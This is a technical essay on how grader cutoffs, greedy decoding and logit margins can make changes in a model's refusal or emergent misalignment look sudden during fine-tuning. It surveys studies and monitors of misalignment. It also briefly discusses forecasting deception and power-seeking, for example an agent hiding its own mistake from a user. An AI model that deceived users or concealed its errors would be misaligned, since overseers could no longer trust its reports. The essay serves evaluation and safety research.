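Sampling replies removes the threshold that greedy decoding imposes, but grading them against a cutoff can introduce another. Suppose a grader scores replies from 0 to 100 and counts those below 30 as misaligned. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, lowering their average from 40 to 20 raises the misalignment rate from 2% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 20, the rate rises only from 31% to 69%. The cutoff matters even less if nearly every reply is either clearly harmless or clearly harmful, because any cutoff between the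 two groups gives nearly the same count.

Graders also use far fewer scores than their scales allow. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that its grader used only about ten different scores. A rate based on a cutoff of 30 therefore mostly counted how often the grader gave one score. If a grader's usual score for one kind of reply changed from 30 to 20, all of those replies would be counted as misaligned at once.

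Studies also use different cutoffs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, uses 44 prompts and counts rubric scores of 4 and 5 as misaligned. Rao and colleagues require a reply to be coherent as well as harmful. They would therefore start counting a reply as misaligned if its coherence rose from 45 to 55 while its alignment score stayed at 20, even though it was no more harmful than before.

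Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, apply two cutoffs. They exclude code, refusals and incoherent text, then call a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the remaining replies have alignment scores below 30. A second grading model gave the same safe or dangerous label to all 36 of their main test runs. The labels therefore did not depend on which of the two models graded the replies, but this agreement doesn't show whether the cutoffs made the change look more sudden.

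A small set of questions can also make the rate change unevenly. Rao and colleagues used eight questions, so if the replies to one of them changed from entirely harmless to entirely harmful, the overall rate would rise by 12.5 percentage points. Drawing more replies to the same eight questions would reduce random noise but not the size of that rise.

Rao and colleagues argue that alignment has no smooth, well-calibrated measure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers one that is at least smooth. For each question $q_i$, the researchers choose a misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and an aligned answer $a_i^-$ of similar length, then calculate

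$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln p(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \ln p(a_i^- \mid q_i)\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. Once they have chosen the answers, the calculation involves no sampling, grading or cutoff. They recommend tracking the two log-probabilities separately where possible, because the difference can also grow when the aligned answer becomes less likely for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

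*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured sampled replies and the relative likelihood of fixed answers in three finished models. The models trained on medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned replies 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. All three also shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of ten validation pairs. The average shifts were almost identical, from 0.290 to 0.296, even though the financial model gave misaligned replies more often. The researchers generated the fixed answers with the medical model, so the pairs may not capture some of what changed in the other two. Taking both measurements at every checkpoint would show whether the likelihoods moved smoothly while the sampled rate jumped.

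### An abrupt turn in the weights

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a transition in the weights while training a very small adapter. According to Truong's summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that the adapter learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of steps. The transition appeared in both the weights and the misaligned behaviour, across several model families and sizes.

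Their adapter had rank 1, the smallest form of LoRA. It adds the product of two vectors, $B$ and $A$, to a frozen weight matrix. $B$ sets the only direction in which the adapter can change the matrix's output, and $A$ determines how large the change is for a given input. Researchers can therefore track what the adapter learns by following how a vector changes during training.

Rao and colleagues describe a measure of how sharply this path turns. If $v_t$ is the vector at step $t$, they calculate

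$$c_t = \cos\left(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\right)$$

The result is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns through a right angle and +1 if it doubles back. The formula doesn't use tokens or grades, so the readout cannot create a spike in the result. But the formula also ignores how far the vector moved, and random noise can easily change the direction of a very small movement, so Rao and colleagues omit such movements.

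An abrupt turn shows that training has begun to push the weights in a new direction. If misalignment starts to rise at the same step of the same run, the turn is evidence that the model has begun to learn something different, and it makes a long, steady drift towards a threshold less plausible. Repeating the result across runs would strengthen this evidence, as would showing that movement in the new direction raises the probability of harmful replies.

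Even then, the scores need not jump at the turn. To a first approximation, a margin changes at each step by the dot product of its gradient and the change in the weights, so a new direction changes how fast the margin moves, but the margin continues from its current value. Suppose a margin starts at 5 nats and falls by 0.01 nats per step until the path turns at step 200, then falls by 0.10 nats per step. The margin is 3 nats at the turn and crosses zero at step 230. This run would contain both a real change in learning at step 200 and a greedy readout effect 30 steps later.

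A pure readout effect is unlikely to explain Turner's result, because the direction of the weights changed as well as the behaviour. Greedy decoding is also an implausible cause, because Rao and colleagues took their evaluation from this line of work and sampled answers to its eight questions at temperature 1. The missing measurement is the log-probability difference between misaligned and aligned answers at every step of the narrow window, which would show whether the scores jumped or only began to move faster.

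Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. With a single rank-1 adapter, the path turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase of harmful training. The measure rose and fell repeatedly in the later phases, with no comparable isolated spike. They found no correlation between the spike and misalignment, and concluded that such internal signals do not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

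Their comparison is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The spike came from the run with a single adapter, but the misalignment rates they compared it with came from a run with larger adapters throughout the model. The size of the gradient also spiked around step 200 in that second run, but they dismiss that spike as spurious. The behavioural tests may also have been too far apart to show whether behaviour changed at step 200. They saved the weights every five steps and tested every 25th checkpoint, which would put the tests 125 steps apart if they counted saved checkpoints.

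Another of their findings is a reason for caution in interpreting sudden changes. At first, about 40 examples of sound advice seemed enough to restore a misaligned model, and further harmful training did not make it misaligned again. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and harmful training could again misalign the model. In the training data, advice quality was confounded with length, and replacing the grader's cutoff with a continuous score would not have fixed that.

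It is not yet known whether a readout effect explains the changes in behaviour that Rao and colleagues report. To find out, they would need to measure sampled misalignment and the log-probabilities of fixed answers every five steps, in the same run that produced the spike.

### Behaviour that changes after the gradient peak

The gradient norm is the size of the gradient, and it measures how strongly the loss changes with the weights at a given step. Arnold and Lörch (2025) compared the timing of changes in the gradient norm and in behaviour during emergent misalignment. They divided the overall change into several order parameters, each describing one aspect of behaviour in plain English. According to Truong, behaviour changed substantially later than the gradient norm peaked, and they interpret the peak as an early warning.

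A delay of this kind doesn't require a second event inside the network. In plain gradient descent, the gradient helps determine how fast a score moves, but behaviour depends on the score's total movement. A harmful reply that starts with a probability of 0.1% must gain 4.7 nats in log-odds to reach 10%. If it gains 2 nats around the gradient peak and then 0.05 nats per step, it reaches 10% about 54 steps later. Greedy decoding could delay the visible change further. Many training runs use optimisers that rescale the gradient, so the weights need not move fastest when the gradient norm is highest.

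Accounts of Arnold and Lörch's results differ on the order of events. Truong describes the order parameters as changing at the same time, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein write that alignment deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. They also write that alignment accounted for about 3% of the total behavioural change, and elsewhere that it deteriorated 97% of the way through training. These figures add up to 100%, so one of them may be a slip. If the 3% figure is right, a sudden change in the overall distribution of replies could come almost entirely from style.

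Nghiem and colleagues tested the timing of an internal signal more directly. They trained a monitor to predict the misalignment rate from a model's activations, then applied it to 24 runs in which the rate crossed 6%, their threshold for dangerous. The monitor's alarm came at the same checkpoint as the crossing in 16 runs, earlier in four and later in four. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so even an alarm at the same checkpoint could have been several steps early or late. The activations they tracked drifted over roughly 60 steps with LoRA but within the first ten under full fine-tuning, so how sharp a change is can depend on the training method.

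The behavioural transition that Arnold and Lörch report could be real or a readout effect, since a delay after the gradient peak is consistent with both. Measuring the log-probability of replies typical of each order parameter, at closely spaced checkpoints from before the gradient peak until after the behaviour changes, would settle the question. The comparison would also need to include the decoding rule and any grader's cutoff.

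### Misalignment plotted against loss

Zhang and colleagues averaged the graders' scores without a cutoff and plotted them against the loss on the harmful training data. In most cases, misalignment increased logarithmically as the loss fell, so each halving of the loss added a similar amount. Du and colleagues' plots of exam performance against loss had a flat stretch followed by a tipping point, but Zhang and colleagues report no comparable threshold.

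The researchers also tested whether different learning-rate schedules could give better-aligned models at the same loss. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, they looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned. In those pairs, the better-aligned run scored at most about 2 points higher out of 100. If some runs had undergone a separate transition to misalignment and others had not, runs with similar losses should have differed more. The comparison covered only one model and one training dataset, so it doesn't rule out such transitions in other models or datasets.

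A readout effect is unlikely in these results because misalignment mostly rises gradually as the loss falls, and the results involve neither greedy decoding nor a cutoff. But misalignment can still rise suddenly during training if the loss falls suddenly. If the loss took 200 steps to halve once and only five steps to halve again, misalignment would increase by about as much in those five steps as in the first 200. In one of the models, Phi-4 trained on financial advice, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. Plotting the scores and the log-probabilities of fixed answers by training step would show whether misalignment rose just as quickly.

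## Tracking margins across checkpoints

Most reports of sudden refusal or misalignment do not give the margin at each checkpoint. Anyone with the weights can measure it with little compute, because one pass of the network over a text gives every logit for the next position. The training loss cannot replace this measurement because it depends on the correct word's probability, not its rank. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni describe runs that fail "silently", in which the loss falls steadily but the correct word never becomes more probable than its near-synonym.

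### Finding the deciding token

The evaluator starts with two checkpoints, one that shows the old behaviour and a later one that shows the new. For each prompt, their greedy replies diverge after some number of shared opening tokens, possibly zero. The prompt and the shared tokens form a prefix, and the next token in each reply forms the pair whose margin the evaluator tracks. The evaluator then feeds the same prefix to every checkpoint. If each checkpoint generated its own text instead, the margins would come from different positions and a plot of them would be of little use.

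The position at which tokens are scored matters a great deal. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning at the first token where their replies differ. It measures how much the later layers' effect on that choice depends on the earlier layers' computation. Scoring the same two tokens at a position before the models disagreed kept only 3% of the measured effect, while scoring at randomly chosen later disagreements kept 56%.

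The first difference between two replies can be trivial. If one begins "I'm sorry" and the other "I am sorry", they differ almost immediately, but both refuse. To check whether the difference matters, the evaluator can add each token to the shared prefix, sample perhaps 20 continuations of each and compare how often the behaviour occurs. If the rates are similar, the evaluator can feed the earlier checkpoint's reply to the later checkpoint and look further along for a position where the later checkpoint's top-ranked token differs from the one in the reply.

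If a behaviour hasn't appeared yet, the evaluator has no second reply to compare. The evaluator can take the new token from a short pilot run or from another model that already shows the behaviour, but then has to guess where the replies will diverge.

### What to record

At each checkpoint, the evaluator records the old token's margin, its strongest competitor and the logits of the top 20 or so tokens. The evaluator also records the log-odds between sets of equivalent openings, because these can cross zero at a different step from the margin. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) builds its refusal set from the tokens most likely to begin each model's refusals and compares it with the rest of the vocabulary. For Gemma 2B, a single token gave an efficient proxy for refusal.

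Measuring some behaviours requires scoring whole phrases. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds up the probabilities of standard refusals in several languages. This total gives more weight to short phrases. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token phrase scores 0.25 and a four-token phrase 0.06. The paper therefore also reports the best phrase's log-probability per token, which would be −0.69 for both phrases in this example. The bias matters less when an evaluator scores the same list of phrases at every checkpoint, because the phrase lengths don't change.

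The greedy reply is also worth saving, because a checkpoint between the first two may diverge from the prefix before the chosen position. The margin at that position then doesn't determine the checkpoint's reply.

### A band for numerical noise

The sign of a margin very close to zero is unreliable, so the plot needs a band around zero. An evaluator can set its width by repeating Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's comparison of solo and batched runs. At 99.9% of steps, batching shifted Qwen2.5-0.5B's gap between the top two tokens by no more than 0.047 nats in FP16, 0.375 in BF16 and 0.00006 in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the eight other factors they tested, including batch size and position in the text, changed the typical shift by more than 30%. One set of measurements per model, number format and type of hardware may therefore be enough, if the texts are as long as those in the real evaluation.

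They doubled the 99.9% figure for their fine-tuning penalty, reasoning that the leading logit might fall by that amount while the runner-up rose by the same amount. But the figure already measures changes in the gap between the two logits, so a band of 0.375 nats on each side of zero is wide enough for one BF16 margin. Doubling it makes more sense for the difference between two checkpoints, where both margins can contain error.

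The software and its settings should stay the same throughout, because an evaluator who updated the software halfway through a series of checkpoints could mistake the effects of the update for those of training. In speculative decoding, for example, a server drafts several tokens with little computation and then has the main model check them in one pass, which changes the rounding. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) found that 6% of 2,700 FP16 replies produced this way differed from ordinary greedy replies. Where the replies diverged, the top two logits were within 0.023 nats of each other, compared with a median gap of 3.0 over all positions. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) found that, in BF16, checking four tokens at a time changed 60% of 150 replies within 128 tokens. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) documents similar divergence between the programs that researchers use to run models.

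### Many prompts, and more checkpoints

For a set of prompts, a plot of the median margin with the 10th and 90th percentiles shows the drift and the spread. The median alone can't show how many answers are about to change, since that depends on how many margins lie near zero. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives that, for small random disturbances, the share of tokens that flip is proportional to the density of margins at zero.

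When the margin falls by the same amount on every prompt, the answers that change are those with positive margins smaller than that amount. Suppose 30 of 200 prompts have margins between 0 and 0.5 nats. If every margin falls by 0.5 nats, those 30 answers change and the greedy behaviour rate rises by 15 percentage points, whether the median margin is 1 nat or 6.

Checkpoints should be closest together around the crossing. One workable rule is to save the weights at every step once the median margin is smaller than the amount it fell over the last two checkpoint intervals. If the run has already finished, the researcher can restart from the last checkpoint before the crossing, with the same data order and optimiser state, and save every step. Prompts whose margins cross much earlier than the median need their own closely spaced checkpoints.

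The evaluator should also sample replies at each checkpoint and report the behaviour rate and the share of votes for each answer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, are inadequate for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if none of 50 independent replies shows a behaviour, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but an exact 95% interval for the rate extends to about 7%.

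### Forecasting a crossing

If a margin has been falling steadily, an evaluator can fit a line to it and estimate when the margin will reach zero. In this invented example, the evaluator has measured the old answer's margin on one prompt at six checkpoints.

| Step | Measured margin (nats) | Fitted line (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 2.60 |
| 200 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| 300 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
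| 400 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The least-squares line falls by 0.40 nats per 100 steps and reaches zero at step 750. A 95% interval for the crossing contains every step $t$ at which the line's height is statistically indistinguishable from zero:

$$|\hat a + \hat b t| \le 2.78\, s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

Here $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are the line's intercept and slope, $n$ is the number of checkpoints, $t_i$ are their steps and $\bar t$ is the average step. The scatter around the line, $s$, is 0.11 nats, and the factor 2.78 comes from Student's t-distribution for six points and two fitted constants. The interval runs from about step 670 to 870. With only the first four checkpoints, the forecast would have been step 696 and the interval would have run from about 500 to 1,330.

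Both intervals assume that errors at different checkpoints are independent, but neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training history, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The greedy answer may also switch back and forth for a while, because a scatter of 0.11 nats equals about 27 steps of drift.

A change of slope causes much larger errors in the predicted crossing. If the learning rate drops to a quarter of its value after step 500 and the drift slows in proportion, the remaining 1.00 nat lasts another 1,000 steps, and the crossing comes at step 1,500. If instead a third token, C, becomes the strongest competitor at step 500 and gains 0.016 nats per step, the crossing comes at about step 563. Both steps are far outside the interval, even though the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the first six measurements.

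Better records would have helped in both cases. Developers usually set the learning-rate schedule in advance, so the evaluator can plot the margin against the sum of the learning rates so far instead of the step number. The line would then stay straight through the slowdown. For C, the evaluator could fit a separate line to the old answer's lead over each rival and take the earliest crossing. C would have trailed by 9 nats at step 0 and by 1 nat at step 500, a trend visible in C's own logit but not in the margin. Neither method would predict a change of slope caused by a reorganisation inside the network.

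### Estimating how often a token would win

A token may win on so few prompts that a test set contains none of them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate such rates for greedy decoding over a whole distribution of inputs. Their simplest method, Gaussian logit difference, records the target token's logit minus the highest logit on many random inputs. It treats these differences as normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

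$$P(\text{target wins}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the earlier formula for the greedy rate over a set of prompts, applied to the far tail. For rare tokens, the difference almost always equals the logit margin.

Tracking margins could reveal a change in the model before any output changes. If a new token's margin averages −6 nats over the inputs, with a standard deviation of 2, the formula predicts that the token wins on 0.13% of them, or fewer than one prompt in a set of 500. If the average rises to −4, the formula predicts 2.3%, or about 11 prompts. This 2-nat rise increases the predicted rate 17-fold.

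Wu and Hilton tested the method on three small transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input. They found the true rates by running about four billion inputs through each model, then for each setting chose up to 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could make about 65,000 calls to the model, too few to estimate such low rates by simple counting.

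Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's final internal vector into two parts, treats them as independent and recombines them into billions of synthetic samples. Two other estimators use importance sampling, which oversamples inputs that favour the target token and then corrects for the oversampling. One chooses each input token independently, using gradients, and the other takes a random walk through possible inputs. The table gives each method's average loss.

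| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.40 for one ten times too high and 6.70 for one ten times too low. Gaussian logit difference barely improved on the best constant guess, and was worse in two of the 24 combinations of model and input type. Even this result relied on Wu and Hilton adjusting the formula with constants fitted to the known rates of other tokens, which an evaluator wouldn't normally have.

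The tail of the normal curve is a likely source of error. A rate of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean, where underestimating the standard deviation by a tenth makes the estimate about 75 times too low. At a rate of 1%, the same mistake makes the estimate about half the true rate. Gaussian logit difference may therefore work better for behaviours that are uncommon but not extremely rare, but Wu and Hilton didn't test that range. Their experiments covered only single-token outputs, and they note that the behaviours people worry about usually involve long replies or actions.

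### Log-likelihood as a warning sign

Some alignment researchers have proposed using the same idea to anticipate dangerous behaviour. On several BIG-Bench tasks, accuracy rose sharply at a certain model size, while the log-likelihood of the correct answer improved smoothly. If deception or power-seeking followed the same pattern, a rising log-likelihood of such behaviour in smaller models would be a warning. In the more cautious version of the proposal, the trend shows whether a behaviour is likely to appear but doesn't show when.

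Critics replied that log-likelihood curves may be just as smooth on tasks where accuracy stayed flat, in which case they can't be used to tell where accuracy is about to jump. A blind test would help settle this. Forecasters would see only the smaller models' likelihoods and the definition of success, then predict the larger models' accuracy.

A likelihood can also rise because a model is getting better at writing in general. Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper on emergent abilities plots the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers, and both rose with training compute until they diverged at a little over $10^{22}$ operations. Plotting only one of them would not have shown the divergence. Comparing the likelihoods of a harmful reply and a harmless one of similar length and style removes much of the effect of general improvement.

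The hardest objection is that, for complex behaviours, nobody knows which strings to score. A refusal has a few dozen common openings, but a deceptive plan could take countless forms. A model might assign a very low probability to a researcher's script for deceiving its user and still deceive that user in its own words, so a low likelihood is only weak evidence that it won't. Asking a model whether it would deceive people gives short answers that are easy to score, but this measures the model's description of itself rather than its behaviour.

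Scoring a decision within a realistic task is more promising. An evaluator could fix the text of an agent's work up to the point where it has found its own mistake, then compare the model's scores for openings that report the mistake with its scores for openings that hide it. Each prefix covers only one decision in one situation, so measuring a broad behaviour would require many.

For narrow behaviours, likelihoods can carry information that the visible text doesn't. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) points out that even when a model is very unlikely to begin a reply with a refusal token such as "Sorry", that token may be much more likely after a toxic prompt than after a harmless one. Tracking likelihoods doesn't guarantee early warning, though. In GradShield's fine-tuning runs, the logit difference and the failure rate began to change at the same time.

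### When the tracked tokens mislead

A model can change how it phrases a behaviour during training. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" as a measure of refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 prompts, and the calculation had to include two versions of the apostrophe. When a refused prompt was paired with an answered one, the refused prompt had the higher score in only about 76% of pairs. If training moved refusals from "I can't" to "I won't", the measure would fall even though the model refused as often as before. Sampling replies at every checkpoint and reporting the share of refusals that use the measured phrases would expose the problem.

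In models that reason before they answer, the first token can be nearly constant. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and sampled their replies. The vast majority of replies opened with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. But forcing the first token to be a safety-related one, such as "Safety", cut the rate of unsafe replies from 49% to 20% in the smaller model and from 37% to 4% in the larger one.

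The margin of "Okay" over a refusal token could therefore stay large and positive while the model's behaviour changed completely. Measuring the margin at the start of the visible answer is better, but that margin depends on the reasoning before it, so the evaluator would have to sample many lines of reasoning at each checkpoint and report the share that leads to each behaviour, along with the margins.

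*GYROval* notes that commercial services rarely expose the probabilities of answer options. If the service allows sampling at a known temperature, the evaluator can estimate the log-odds from the observed rate $p$ as $\ln(p/(1-p))$, with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$ for $n$ replies. With 200 replies, the standard error is 0.14 nats at a rate of 50% and 0.71 nats at a rate of 1%. Sampling can therefore locate a crossing fairly well, but it tracks a behaviour poorly while that behaviour is still rare.

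Training can also act directly on the tokens that an evaluator tracks. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes fine-tuning in which every reply starts with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. The token usually matches the rest of the reply, but according to the paper this is not guaranteed. The margin between the two special tokens could therefore stay the same while the replies after them changed. Likewise, a developer who trained a model never to begin with "Sure" would improve the tracked margin even if the model still complied but began with "Of course" instead. Keeping some openings out of training and tracking them separately would help detect this.

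Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's penalty widens the lead of whichever token is ahead, so a growing margin under such training isn't evidence that the model has learned more about which answer is right.

### Whether to evaluate at temperature zero

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using greedy decoding to remove sampling noise from a comparison of checkpoints. In the earlier true/false example, where the probability of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, greedy decoding triples the variance from 1/12 to 1/4.

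The average can also change. In a second example, the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. Greedy decoding raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4 and increases the variance about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

In the first example, scoring a single sampled reply per question also gives a total variance of 1/4, so greedy decoding has no advantage over one sample. The sampling part of that variance is 1/6, and it shrinks as the evaluator draws more replies, so four replies per question halve the total. With greedy decoding, all of the variance comes from differences between questions, so only adding questions reduces it. When the answer is a single token, Miller recommends using that token's probability as the score, which removes the sampling part.

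Miller also recommends comparing models question by question. If scores at two checkpoints have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 across questions, using the difference on each question cuts the variance of the comparison by 90%. Neighbouring checkpoints usually agree on most questions, so the reduction should be large.

As Miller acknowledges, this case against temperature zero doesn't apply when the greedy output is the subject of study. Users of a product that decodes greedily get the greedy answer. Reporting that a checkpoint complies with a harmful request 48% of the time at temperature 1 would misdescribe a product that refuses it every time. It would also miss the point at which the margin crosses zero and the product starts complying every time.

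A greedy test can just as easily underrate a model. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 replies to each question at each of 16 or more temperatures. They describe a common group of questions that models get wrong under greedy decoding but solve fairly often with slight randomness. A greedy test would correctly count these as failures for a product that decodes greedily, but would underrate a product that samples.

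### Reading the measurements together

A jump can be harmful even if it is a readout effect. If a customer-support agent's deciding token changes from escalating a case to denying it, every customer with that request gets a denial, although the margin may have moved by only a hundredth of a nat. The change can also spread when developers train one model on another's greedy replies. A crossing in the first model would switch all the training examples for that prompt, and the second model's scores would move a long way towards an answer that the first barely preferred. A behaviour that has only just crossed the threshold may take little further training to reverse, though.

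A network can change abruptly inside even when the margin changes smoothly, because the margin combines contributions from many components that can offset one another. One component's contribution to the old answer's margin might drop from 2 nats to 0 in a single step while another's rises from 0 to 1.99. The margin would fall by only 0.01 nats, but the model would now reach its answer in a different way, and its behaviour on other prompts could change suddenly. Detecting this requires measuring the components themselves or testing a wider range of prompts.

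The table lists common combinations for one prompt, with sampling at temperature 1.

| Old answer's margin | Sampled rate of the new behaviour | Greedy output | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily through zero | Rises gradually | Changes suddenly | Readout effect | Other prompts and internal measurements |
| Drops sharply through zero | Jumps | Changes suddenly | The scores jumped | Save every step around the drop |
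| Drops sharply but stays positive | Jumps | Old behaviour throughout | A jump in the scores that greedy decoding hides | Sampled replies to other prompts |
| Falls steadily but stays positive | Rises gradually | Old behaviour throughout | A crossing may be coming | Forecast from each rival's logit |
| Stays inside the noise band | Steady | Switches back and forth | Numerical noise | Repeat in 32-bit arithmetic |
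| Stays well above zero | Rises | Changes suddenly | Another token decides, or the phrasing has changed | Find again where the replies part |
| Stays well above zero | High throughout | Old behaviour throughout | Sampled replies reach the new behaviour by other routes | Group sampled replies by where they leave the greedy one |
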